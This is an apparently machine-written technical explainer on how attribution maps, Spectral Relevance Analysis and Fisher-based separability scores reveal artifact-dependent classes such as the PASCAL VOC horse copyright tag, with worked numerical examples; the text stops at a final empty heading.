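# Detecting artifact-dependent classes in large image datasets with attribution statistics

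## Artifacts in labelled image datasets and why test accuracy misses them

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows. It learns from a labelled dataset, a collection of images in which people have recorded what each one contains. Each kind of object they label is a class. Training rewards the classifier for matching the labels, whether or not it uses the object to do so. If the photographs of one class tend to share something else, such as a logo in the corner, a white border or one photographer's studio backdrop, the classifier may learn that instead and still answer correctly. Attribution statistics are a family of methods for finding the classes where this has happened, in datasets too large for anyone to look through.

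The standard example is the horse class of PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 classes. About a fifth of its horse photographs carry a source tag, a small line of copyright text at the bottom, usually on the left. The benchmark's creators and users overlooked the tag for nine years. Then Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, traced the predictions of a Fisher vector classifier back to the image's pixels. This older kind of model describes many small patches of the image, summarises how they deviate from typical patches, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. On a tagged photograph, almost all the support for "horse" came from the tag rather than the animal.

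In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) showed that the tag alone could change the classifier's prediction. When they edited it out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the prediction changed from car to horse. They edited only a few images, but the classifier relies on the tag across the class. Averaged over a sample of horse photographs, the support for the horse prediction is concentrated along the bottom edge and in the bottom-left corner.

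Clever Hans behaviour is named after a horse that became famous around 1900 for seeming to do arithmetic, when he was in fact watching his trainer's reactions. A classifier shows this behaviour when it gives the right answer on the basis of a spurious feature, which is any feature that it uses as evidence for a class but that is not part of the class object. An artifact is an image property unrelated to the labelled object, such as a watermark, border or source tag, that is more frequent in one class than in others. An artifact in a dataset becomes a spurious feature only when a classifier relies on it.

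Not every classifier relies on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the same test on a deep neural network that was first trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection, and then adapted to PASCAL VOC. Erasing the tag left its output practically unchanged. They credit the earlier training, which had already taught the network what horses look like. They also note that the Fisher vector pipeline cuts the image into regions and gives each region its own set of numbers, which makes a pattern that is always in one corner easy to learn. Deep networks can also rely on the tag. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a deep model trained to treat horses as anomalies among ImageNet photographs gave its highest scores to the same tag. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same for a network that has a distribution of possible weights instead of one fixed set. On two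 example images, the tag was highly relevant in 95% of the maps drawn from that distribution.

### Why the test set did not reveal the tag

Researchers evaluate a classifier on a test set of images that they hold back from training. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2007) describes splitting one pool of images evenly into training and test halves, with each class about equally common in both. The training half has 287 horse images and the test half has 274. If a fifth of the test horse images also carried the tag, a classifier could identify about 55 of them from the tag alone.

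Such a tag can raise average precision, the benchmark's measure. To compute it, the benchmark ranks all test images by the classifier's confidence that they show a horse, then averages the precision (the share of true horses among the images ranked so far) at eleven levels of recall (the share of all horses found so far). If a tag appears on a fifth of the horse images and on no others, a classifier can use it to rank that fifth at the top without error. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% for horses, its fourth-best class, and the deep network scored 81.60%. For sheep, their scores differed by almost 25 points. A reader of the results table would have concluded that both models recognised horses about equally well.

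The tag cannot explain the whole score, since four fifths of the horse photographs lack it. Many of the others come from show-jumping events, where the Fisher vector classifier relied on hurdles and obstacles that also appear in the test images.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. A model can label every image correctly by using the object's shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or the object's location, which happened to match the object type in both the training and test images. No test on images from the same distribution can distinguish these three rules, and an ordinary network trained on this dataset learned to use location. Test images that break one of the regularities, for example by randomising the objects' size, would expose a rule that depends on it. For PASCAL VOC, this would have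 required deliberately collecting images of horses without the tag and cars with it, which someone could only do if they already knew about the tag.

The PASCAL VOC dataset contains watermarked horse photographs even though its images were collected carefully. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues explain that they retrieved 500,000 images from the photo-sharing site Flickr by keyword (for horses the list included "dressage", "steeplechase" and "paddock"), removed near-duplicates and drew images at random for annotation, so that no researcher's taste would shape the selection. They called the result very "unbiased". The only bias they found was a surplus of Christmas and winter scenes, because they had queried Flickr in January and it returned recent uploads first. But they did not restrict who had taken the pictures, and *Towards Explainable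 Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse photographs from Flickr very often had a copyright watermark. The annotators recorded each object's class, position and viewpoint, and whether something cut it off, but their form had no field for text in the corner of an image.

ImageNet repeats these conditions on more than a hundred times the scale. The name usually refers to the part of the collection used in a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that this part has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class and close to 1,300 in most classes. Each class also has 50 validation images and 100 test images. The organisers gathered these in the same way as the training images, by querying Flickr and other search engines in several languages, so an artifact common in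 the sources is likely to appear in both the training and the evaluation images. Paid online workers then voted on whether each image contained the object. The labels are good, and a manual check of 1,500 test images found only five errors. But that check does not detect artifacts, because a watermarked photograph of a horse is still correctly labelled as a horse.

### Class scores, attribution maps and AUC

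For every image, a classifier trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores, one per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. An attribution map breaks one of those scores down. It gives every pixel (or every internal feature, in some methods) a number that is positive where the pixel supported the prediction and negative where it opposed it. The method that exposed the horse tag, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the class score and works backwards through the model, dividing each unit's share among the inputs that contributed to it, until the whole score has arrived at the pixels. The pixel values then add up to the score:

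f(x) = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d

where f(x) is the class score for image x and R_p is the relevance of pixel p. If the score for "horse" were 10 and the pixels of the tag summed to 8, the rest of the picture, horse included, would have contributed 2. Drawn as colours over the image, such a map is also called a heatmap. It is evidence about what the model used, by one method's accounting. Erasing the tag and watching the prediction fail is a separate and more direct test.

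Experiments in this field often measure how well a score separates affected images or classes from clean ones. The usual metric is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random affected case scores higher than a random clean one. For example, suppose two images with a tag score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without a tag score 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a tagged image with an untagged one, and the tagged image scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

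A high AUC can make a method look more useful than it is when positive cases are rare. Suppose 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had an artifact and a score ranked them with an AUC of 0.95. On average, an affected class would still rank below about 50 of the 990 clean ones, which someone would have to check first. The PASCAL VOC organisers dropped the AUC after 2006 partly because many entries already scored above 95%, and average precision showed the differences between them more clearly.

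### Artifacts, context and backdoors

The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats by the water. It predicted "aeroplane" for a shipwreck on land. In some photographs, the sails lowered the score for "boat" because they interrupted the horizon.

Water is not part of a boat, so it is a spurious feature, as the tag is. Lapuschkin and colleagues sensibly distinguish the two, calling the water "contextual" and the tag "artefactual". Water is evidence for boats outside the dataset too, so it may be a legitimate and useful cue for a classifier that sorts holiday pictures. The copyright tag has no such connection with horses outside the collection. Relying on either feature can cause errors, as the shipwreck shows, but a classifier that relies on water fails on unusual boats, while one that relies on the tag fails on any horse without a tag and nothing else familiar around it.

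Whether a feature is context or part of the subject depends on what the class is meant to mean. Hurdles are context if the class is "horse" and part of the subject if the class is "show jumping". Sand and sea are background to a boat, but they were the subject of "New Zealand beach", a class in an early edition of the ImageNet competition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes the intended rule in its toy example as "in the eye of the beholder", even if most people would go by shape. A statistic can therefore show that a classifier relies on hurdles, but someone who knows what the class is for has to decide whether that is a fault.

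An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a trigger pattern to training images and changing their labels to a target class. For example, the attacker might add a small grey square to photographs of dogs, buses and chairs and relabel them all "horse", hoping that the trained classifier will predict "horse" whenever the square appears.

The important difference between a backdoor and an artifact is what else the image contains. A tagged horse photograph normally shows a horse, because a person chose the label by looking at the animal. The tag and the animal both predict the label, so the classifier can use either or both; the deep network described above used the animal. In the relabelled dog photograph, only the square predicts "horse". The classifier therefore has to learn this trigger unless it memorises individual images, and the support in its attribution maps should concentrate on the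 square. An artifact can receive anything from nearly all of the support to none. This is a reason to expect artifacts to be harder to detect than backdoors, and researchers have since tested this by planting both.

The word "poisoned" blurs this distinction. In computer security, poisoned data are training data that an adversary has tampered with, for example to plant a backdoor. *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (Anders, Marinč and colleagues, 2019) instead uses "artifactual and poisoned classes" for ImageNet classes on which a model shows Clever Hans behaviour. In this literature, a poisoned class is one in which some images carry an artifact that the model has learned to use, whether or not an attacker put it there. A class can therefore be poisoned for one model and not for another. The horse class of PASCAL VOC was poisoned for the Fisher vector classifier but, as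 far as the test of erasing the tag can show, not for the deep network it was compared with.

### Too many maps to read

A single attribution map can reveal an artifact, but only if someone looks at the right one. Checking maps by hand was manageable for PASCAL VOC. At five seconds a map, reading one for each ImageNet training image would take about 1,800 hours, or 44 working weeks, and the result would hold for only one model. Sampling ten random maps per class would still leave 10,000 to read. The sample would include at least one affected image about 89% of the time if a fifth of the class carried the artifact, but would miss an artifact on one image in a hundred about 90% of the time. The reader also has to notice the pattern, which takes a sharp eye and, as Anders and colleagues point out, knowledge of the subject.

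One number per class is a simple summary, but it can hide an artifact found in only a minority of the images. The first such number tried, by Lapuschkin and colleagues, was the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box divided by the average inside it, so a high ratio means heavy use of surroundings. For the Fisher vector classifier, the ratio was 1.08 for boats, 0.70 for aeroplanes and 0.40 for horses, which ranked eighth among the twenty classes, behind potted plants. The ratio is an average over the class, and most horse images had no copyright tag to raise it. It also doesn't distinguish a copyright tag from a stretch of open water, and it needs bounding boxes, which ImageNet has for only about 40% of its training images. Detecting something like the horse tag requires a statistic that is sensitive to a minority of a class's maps resembling one another and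 differing from the rest, which is why Spectral Relevance Analysis begins by clustering the maps. The result then has to be condensed into a score that can be used to choose which of the 1,000 classes to inspect first.

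## From single images to groups of attribution maps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) sorts the attribution maps of one class into groups of similar maps, so a person can review a handful of groups instead of hundreds of images. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in the same study that tested the horse tag. The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and its settings affect which groups appear.

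### Dividing a class score among the pixels

A neural network computes a class score layer by layer. Each unit multiplies the activations of the units below it by learned weights, adds up the products and, in most image classifiers, replaces a negative sum with zero. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP, which passes the score back through these layers to the pixels. Under its conservation rule, the relevance adds up to the class score not only at the pixels but in every layer on the way there:

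f(x) = total relevance in the last hidden layer = … = total relevance of the pixels

This rule alone does not make a map meaningful. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample that satisfies it but assigns every input the same sign as the score. On an image with a positive score, no pixel could then count against the class, which is rarely realistic. They define LRP as a set of constraints, and several formulas satisfy them. The basic one divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to its sum:

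R_i←j = R_j · z_ij / Σ_h z_hj, with z_ij = a_i · w_ij

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, a_i is the activation of input i, and w_ij is the weight of the connection between them. The sum in the denominator runs over all inputs of unit j. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of its shares from all of them.

A small network with three input pixels can illustrate the calculation. One pixel is on the copyright tag, one on the horse and one in the sky, and all three have the value 1. Hidden unit A has a weight of 3 for the tag and 1 for the horse, so its activation is 4. Hidden unit B has a weight of 3 for the horse and −1 for the sky, so its activation is 2. The output unit has a weight of 2 for A and 1 for B, so the score for "horse" is 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10.

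In the backward pass, A receives a relevance of 8 and B a relevance of 2, because those were their contributions to the 10. Three quarters of A's sum came from the tag, so the tag gets 6 of A's 8 and the horse gets the other 2. B's sum was 3 − 1 = 2, so the horse gets 3/2 of B's relevance and the sky gets −1/2 of it.

| Pixel | Relevance through A | Relevance through B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
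| Tag | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Horse | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sky | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The tag supplied more of the score than the horse did, and the sky counted slightly against it.

In real networks, most units also have a bias, a constant added to the sum whatever the image contains, and the bias receives a share of the relevance. If unit A had a bias of 1, its activation would be 5, and a fifth of its relevance would never reach a pixel. The pixels' relevance values then add up only approximately to the score. A pixel with the value 0 contributes nothing to any sum, so the basic formula gives it no relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues encountered this problem in networks that play video games, where the black background consists of zeros, and used a different formula for the lowest layer. A black border could disappear from a map in the same way if the network receives black as zero.

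The basic formula also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit's inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, their sum is 0.1, and the formula assigns them 50 times and −49 times the unit's relevance. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator, which prevents this but loses some relevance. The αβ-rule divides the relevance among positive and negative contributions separately, with factors α and β that add up to 1. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. For unit B, which has a relevance of 2 to divide, the rules give noticeably different answers:

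| Rule | Horse | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 3 | −1 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | −2 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 |

All four rules conserve the total relevance, but one discards the evidence against the class. For the deep network on PASCAL VOC, Lapuschkin and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1 throughout. For the Fisher vector classifier, they had to spread the relevance of each local patch description evenly over the patch, so its maps look coarser. The ImageNet study by Anders, Marinč and colleagues later grew into a longer paper, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020), which combined several rules in one network: the ε-rule near the output, the γ-rule in the middle and, at the input, a rule for values with a known range, such as pixels. In *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021)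 describe assigning the right rule to each layer as the biggest practical challenge in implementing such methods. Their open-source package Zennit assigns the rules for common networks, and its companions CoRelAy and ViRelAy run the clustering and display the results.

### Which score, which colours, which resolution

LRP can explain any of an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 class scores. Anders, Marinč and colleagues always explained the score of the true label, even when the network predicted another class. An image labelled "horse" that the network classifies as a cow still gets a map of the evidence for and against "horse". This makes the maps within a class comparable. If each map explained the network's own prediction instead, some clusters would only separate images by predicted class.

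A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), and LRP assigns a relevance to each. Both studies added the three relevances together. A pixel with relevances of 3, −1 and 0.5 gets 2.5, and the total over the image stays the same. Adding them discards any information about which colour mattered, so Anders, Weber and colleagues kept the channels separate when they tested the method on handwritten digits with an artificial colour as the artifact.

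The two studies differ in resolution. PASCAL VOC photographs vary in shape, and the Fisher vector classifier shrinks only those with a side longer than 480 pixels. Its maps therefore vary in shape too, so one can't be subtracted from another pixel by pixel. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each map into a regular grid of 20 by 20 cells and summed the relevance in each cell, which gives 400 numbers per image. They report that this also speeds up the analysis and makes the results more robust. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave qualitatively the same results.

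VGG-16, the network in the ImageNet study, takes only images of 224 by 224 pixels, so all its maps already have the same shape. Anders, Marinč and colleagues kept every pixel, or 50,176 numbers per image. Neither full resolution nor a coarser grid is plainly better. On a 20 by 20 grid, each cell would cover about 11 by 11 pixels. Watermarks whose positions differ by a few pixels would often fall into the same cells and look alike, but a very small watermark would be hard to tell from anything else in its cell. Full resolution preserves the watermark's outline, but also every small shift in its position.

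### From distances to clusters

SpRAy treats each class separately, which keeps the number of comparisons manageable. A class with 1,300 maps has about 844,000 pairs, while all 1.28 million ImageNet training images would form about 820 billion.

1. Compute the distance between every two maps. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels.
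2. Link each map to its k nearest neighbours. Anders, Marinč and colleagues used k = 10. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of images, which is between five and six for the 274 horse images in the test set.
3. Make the links symmetric. An unusual map has ten nearest neighbours like any other, but it may not be among the ten nearest neighbours of a single one of them. The affinity w_ij of maps i and j is 1 if each is among the other's neighbours, 0.5 if this holds in one direction only, and 0 otherwise. (Lapuschkin and colleagues counted a link in either direction as 1.)
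4. Form the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2). W is the table of all affinities, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix that contains the degree of each map, d_i, which is the sum of its affinities.
5. Compute the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. The ImageNet study kept 32. Each eigenvector has one entry per image, so every image now has 32 numbers in place of 50,176.
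6. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm on these numbers, such as k-means, which looks for a chosen number of centres and assigns each image to the nearest one.

Steps 4 and 5 do most of the work. An eigenvector v assigns a number v_i to each map, and for an eigenvector of length 1 the eigenvalue is

λ = ½ Σ w_ij (v_i/√d_i − v_j/√d_j)²

where the sum runs over all i and j. The eigenvalue is small when linked maps have nearly the same number, after the correction for their degrees. If the graph consists of two parts with no link between them, each part can have its own constant value and the sum is still 0. The number of zero eigenvalues is therefore the number of unconnected parts. There is always at least one. In real data the parts are rarely unconnected, and several eigenvalues are close to zero instead.

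A small example has six images whose maps form two triangles. Images 1, 2 and 3 are mutual neighbours with affinities of 1, and so are images 4, 5 and 6. Image 4 is also a neighbour of image 3, but not the other way round, so their affinity is 0.5. Image 3 therefore has one more neighbour than the others, which a real nearest-neighbour graph would not allow, but this keeps the example small. The degrees are 2.5 for images 3 and 4, and 2 for the rest.

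The eigenvalues of this graph's normalised Laplacian are about 0, 0.13, 1.3, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.57. The large gap after the second eigenvalue, called the eigengap, indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.13 is proportional to (1, 1, 0.83, −0.83, −1, −1). Its signs separate the two triangles, and the link between images 3 and 4 pulls their values slightly towards each other. With the first two eigenvectors as coordinates, images 1 and 2 are both at (0.39, 0.43) and image 3 is at (0.44, 0.36). Images 4, 5 and 6 mirror these positions, with negative second coordinates. A standard clustering algorithm would find these two groups.

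The eigengap depends on how strongly the triangles are connected. Without the link, the first two eigenvalues are both 0 and the other four are 1.5. If the link has an affinity of 1, the second eigenvalue rises to 0.20 and the third falls to 1.17, which still leaves a clear gap between them. If all six images are mutual neighbours, the first eigenvalue is 0 and the other five are 1.2, so the only jump comes after the first eigenvalue and there is one group.

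Ulrike von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) recommends using the eigengap to choose the number of clusters, but warns that it gives ambiguous results on ambiguous data. Lapuschkin and colleagues recreated one of its demonstrations, with points drawn from four normal distributions centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. At a standard deviation of 0.2, the four groups do not overlap and exactly four eigenvalues are zero. At 0.4, those four are no longer all zero, but a clear gap still follows them. At 0.8, the groups overlap so much that there is no distinct gap, although the points still come from four sources. A missing eigengap is therefore weak evidence that a class has only one kind of map.

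For the horse images, the eigenvalues computed from the Fisher vector classifier's maps show gaps after the third and fourth values. The four clusters contain maps that highlight a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in portrait photographs, and the tag in landscape photographs. The tag takes up two clusters, presumably because fitting portrait and landscape maps to the same square grid moves and stretches it differently. The number of clusters can therefore differ from the number of features a model uses.

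Lapuschkin and colleagues also clustered the photographs and the maps of the deep network, which did not rely on the tag. In both cases the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single connected group. Photographs with similar scenes and colours lay near one another, and a line of copyright text covers too few pixels to affect that. The tag clusters appear only in the maps of a model that uses the tag, which is a good reason to cluster maps instead of images.

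The original study does not explain why it uses spectral clustering instead of a simpler method. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, suggest that the reason may be cluster shape. Running k-means directly on the maps works best when each cluster is a compact ball. Spectral clustering uses a graph of nearest neighbours, so it can also find long or curved clusters, in which each map resembles the next but the two ends have little in common.

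A person still has to inspect the clusters. To make this easier, both studies plot every image as a point on a plane, using methods designed to keep similar items close together (t-SNE in the first study, UMAP in the second). Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the points' positions from the affinities, while Anders, Weber and colleagues used the eigenvectors so that the visible groups would correspond more closely to the cluster labels. Someone also has to judge whether an unusual cluster reflects a fault or a valid strategy, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes.

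### What counts as a similar map

Every step after the first depends on how the distance between maps is measured. Suppose two maps each have all their relevance on a single pixel, with a value of 1. The Euclidean distance between them is 0 if the pixel is the same in both and √2 if it isn't, whether the two pixels are neighbours or in opposite corners. Euclidean distance therefore works for artifacts in a fixed place, such as a border or a watermark that a website puts in the same corner of every image. A logo whose position varies between images produces maps that are as far from one another as from the rest of the class.

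Anders, Marinč and colleagues also tried the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the shapes of two patterns and ignores where they are. It treats the relevance in each map as an amount of material spread over the pixels and looks for the best way to match the material in one map to that in the other. A match is good if pixels that are far apart in the first map correspond to pixels equally far apart in the second. In symbols, it minimises

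Σ (d(p, p′) − d(q, q′))² · π(p, q) · π(p′, q′)

where p and p′ are pixels of the first map, q and q′ are pixels of the second, d is the distance between two pixels of the same map, and π(p, q) is the amount of relevance at p that is matched with q. Only distances within a map enter the formula, so shifting or rotating a pattern makes no difference. Three relevant pixels that form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 still form that triangle after a move to another corner, and the distance between the two maps is 0.

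The clusters were hard to interpret, although this tolerance should have helped with movable artifacts. Judging by the formula, one likely reason is that the Gromov-Wasserstein distance discards position, which carries information about what the relevant object is. A compact spot of relevance on a watermark and an equally compact spot on a horse's head have the same shape, so the distance between their maps is also close to 0. Calculating the distance also takes a lot of computation, because a full ImageNet map has about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels.

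Aligning the images first avoids the problem, but only if they can be matched to a common template, which photographs of horses or laptops don't have. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes a version of SpRAy for brain scans that warps every map onto a standard brain template before clustering, so that a given position corresponds to the same anatomical spot in every patient. It then reduces the maps to a resolution of 2 mm. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) describes the same reduction and uses the eigengap to choose the clusters.

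Another option is to stop LRP partway and cluster the relevance of the network's internal features. Delzer and Bender point out that this can separate overlapping image properties, such as a background texture and a colour cast. Both cover the whole picture on a pixel map, but deep in the network they may belong to different channels, which are groups of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions. Whether this also helps with movable artifacts depends on whether the analysis keeps the position of each unit. If it does, a shifted logo still changes the map. Adding up the relevance within each channel would instead leave one number per pattern, wherever the pattern appears.

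### The network that recognised aeroplanes by their padding

Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the horse tag when they developed SpRAy, so finding it again was a check that the method works. The first unexpected finding concerned the deep network, which had passed the test of erasing the tag. Its average precision for aeroplanes was 88.08%, its second-best result among the twenty classes, and the researchers had looked through heatmaps for all of those classes without noticing anything wrong.

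The classes were ranked by their second eigenvalue, lowest first, because a low value means that a class's maps almost fall into separate parts. For the deep network, "aeroplane" came third. Its eigenvalues also rose unusually fast, with large gaps between several of the smallest. The photographs alone could explain part of this, because many show a plane in flight against a clear blue sky, and these form a cluster even without a model. But they did not explain one small cluster of the network's maps, in which strong positive relevance ran along the top and bottom edges of the picture.

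Those edges were added during preprocessing. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers shrank each image until its longer side measured 256 pixels, then filled the missing area by repeating the border pixels, which is a common practice. Finally, they cut out the central 227 by 227 pixels. When a landscape photograph shows a plane in the sky, the padding adds smooth blue bands above and below the photograph, while a street scene gets bands of vertical streaks. The network had learned to treat smooth bands as evidence for an aeroplane.

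The software created this artifact while preparing the PASCAL VOC images for the network, so nobody could have found it by looking through the original files. The test images went through the same preparation, so nobody could have detected it from the test score either. The ratio of relevance outside the object's bounding box to relevance inside it was low for this class because the network mostly used the planes. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the padding consistently but not predominantly.

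To test the explanation, they made the images square in five other ways and measured the average change in the score for "aeroplane", compared with repeating the border pixels. They mirrored the edge of the image, cropped the image to a square without padding, or filled the bands with sky blue, a random single colour or random noise. On aeroplane images, all five lowered the average score, with noise lowering it most and sky blue least. Noise also removed the relevance at the edges while leaving the rest of the map almost the same. In two examples shown in the study, sky blue raised the score slightly.

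The test images without aeroplanes gave a matching result. Mirroring, cropping and noise reduced their aeroplane scores further, while bands of a suitable single colour raised them. The researchers then split these images into about 3,800 landscape photographs, which get bands at the top and bottom, and about 900 portrait photographs, which get them at the sides. Single-colour padding had a larger effect at the top and bottom. This fits the way people photograph planes, because pointing a camera upwards keeps roofs and trees out of the picture, so the top and bottom edges are often plain sky.

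These tests are strong evidence that the padding affects the score, because all of them except cropping change little else in the image. Cropping also enlarges the object and removes its surroundings. The tests do not measure how many predictions depend on the padding. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that this network might produce many false alarms with a camera pointed at the sky, but they did not test this.

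The same class also shows that eigenvalues can fail to reveal a strategy clearly. The Fisher vector classifier relied on plain background to recognise aeroplanes, especially in the top left quarter of the image, and counted anything that interrupted that background, including parts of the aeroplane, as evidence against the class. The researchers could see this by looking closely at the two-dimensional arrangement of the maps, but it was much less apparent in the eigenvalues. A strategy that a model applies to most of a class may not form a separate cluster, because there may be too few other maps to separate it from.

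## Scoring and ranking classes by how well their groups separate

Lapuschkin and colleagues chose which clusters to inspect by looking for gaps in each class's eigenvalues. This means reading twenty short lists of numbers per model for the twenty classes of PASCAL VOC, but a thousand for ImageNet. Each list takes judgement, since a class may have several gaps or no clear one.

Anders, Marinč and colleagues considered this impractical for 1,000 classes, so they replaced the reading with a separability score, τ, which a computer can calculate for every class and use to rank the classes.

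A computer could also measure the gap itself. *A Simple Approach to Automated Spectral Clustering* (2021) calculates a relative eigengap and uses it to choose the settings of a clustering algorithm. On a set of face photographs, settings with a larger relative eigengap generally grouped the faces more accurately. Ranking ImageNet classes requires a score that is comparable between different sets of images, but that experiment only compared different ways of clustering the same photographs.

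### Scatter within and between clusters

The score τ comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936 to tell iris species apart by their flower measurements. The method needs labeled groups, such as flowers of known species. Nobody knows in advance which strategy lies behind each attribution map, so the k-means algorithm clusters the images by the 32 numbers that the spectral step gives each of them, and these clusters serve as the labels.

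Two quantities describe how well the clusters separate. The within-cluster scatter measures how far the images lie from the mean of their own cluster:

S_w = Σ_c Σ_(i in c) (x_i − m_c)(x_i − m_c)ᵀ

The between-cluster scatter measures how far the cluster means lie from the mean of the whole class:

S_b = Σ_c (m_c − m)(m_c − m)ᵀ

Here x_i is the position of image i, m_c is the mean of cluster c, and m is the mean of all images in the class. Both scatters are 32 × 32 matrices when each image is described by 32 numbers. If each image has only one number, they are sums of squares, and the score for one clustering is S_b divided by S_w.

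Suppose a class has eight images, six in one cluster at −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and two in another at 0.9 and 1.1. The cluster means are 0 and 1. Four images in the first cluster and both in the second are 0.1 from their cluster's mean, and the other two are exactly at theirs, so the within-cluster scatter is 6 × 0.1² = 0.06. The mean of all eight images is 0.25, so the between-cluster scatter is 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The ratio is 0.625 / 0.06, or about 10.4.

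Moving the pair to 0.4 and 0.6 halves the distance between the clusters. This cuts the scatter between them to a quarter and leaves the scatter within them unchanged, so the ratio of the two also falls to a quarter.

| Positions of the eight images | Between | Within | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six around 0, two around 1 | 0.625 | 0.06 | 10.4 |
| Six around 0, two around 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
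| Evenly spaced at 0, 1, 2, … 7 | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |

The last row contains no groups, yet its ratio is well above zero. When k-means is set to find two clusters, it splits the row in the middle, and the two halves have different means. A class with a low score may therefore have no real groups. The score is useful for comparing classes, but no fixed value marks the point where real groups begin.

Class size affects even the comparison, because the within-cluster scatter is a sum over images while the between-cluster scatter is a sum over clusters. If each of the eight images appeared twice, the within-cluster scatter would double and the ratio would fall from 10.4 to 5.2, although the groups would be just as distinct. By this formula, a class of 732 images would score about 1.8 times as high as a class of 1,300 with the same arrangement of clusters. Most ImageNet classes have close to 1,300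 images, so this should affect only a minority of the ranking. Scores from small examples like these also can't be compared with scores from ImageNet.

### Why small clusters can score highly

Textbook versions of Fisher discriminant analysis usually multiply each cluster's term in S_b by the number of points in the cluster. Anders, Marinč and colleagues left this weighting out, which makes a large difference to small clusters. Take a class of 1,300 maps that falls into two clusters whose means are a distance D apart:

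| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | S_b without weighting | S_b with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 D² | 325 D² |
| 20% | 0.68 D² | 208 D² |
| 1% | 0.98 D² | 13 D² |

If clusters were weighted by size, a cluster of 13 maps would produce only 1/25 as much between-cluster scatter as an even split, but without the weighting it produces almost twice as much. Leaving out the weighting suits the search for artifacts, which may affect only a small part of a class.

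A drawback of τ is that it does not indicate how common a strategy is. A class with a watermark on a fifth of its images can get the same score as a class with a dozen unusual photographs.

### Finding the best direction

With 32 numbers per image, the clusters may be far apart in one number and overlap in another. Fisher discriminant analysis looks for the weighted sum of the numbers that separates the clusters best. If w contains the weights, the ratio for that sum is

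J(w) = (wᵀ S_b w) / (wᵀ S_w w)

At the maximum, a small change in w leaves the ratio unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives

S_b w = λ S_w w

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. Applying the two scatter matrices to w gives the same vector, up to the factor λ. Multiplying both sides on the left by wᵀ shows that λ equals J(w), so the largest eigenvalue is the highest ratio any direction can achieve.

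Suppose each of the eight images has a second number. The cluster means are again 1 apart in this number, but the within-cluster scatter is 0.6, ten times that of the first number. The second number alone gives a ratio of only 1.04. If the two numbers are uncorrelated within the clusters, the best direction gives the first number ten times the weight of the second and reaches a ratio of 11.5. This is slightly better than the 10.4 from the first number alone, because the second number, though noisy, still provides some information about which cluster an image belongs to.

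The calculation needs the 32 numbers from the spectral step instead of the full maps. A full map has 50,176 pixels and a class has at most 1,300 maps, so there is almost always some weighted sum of pixels that takes exactly the same value for every map in a cluster and a different value for each cluster. For that sum, the within-cluster scatter is zero and the ratio is infinite, whether or not the class contains real groups.

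A class with k clusters can have up to k − 1 directions that separate them. Anders, Marinč and colleagues used only the direction with the largest eigenvalue. One very distinct cluster is therefore enough for a high score, and other clusters that separate along different directions may add little to the score.

### Averaging over 29 clusterings

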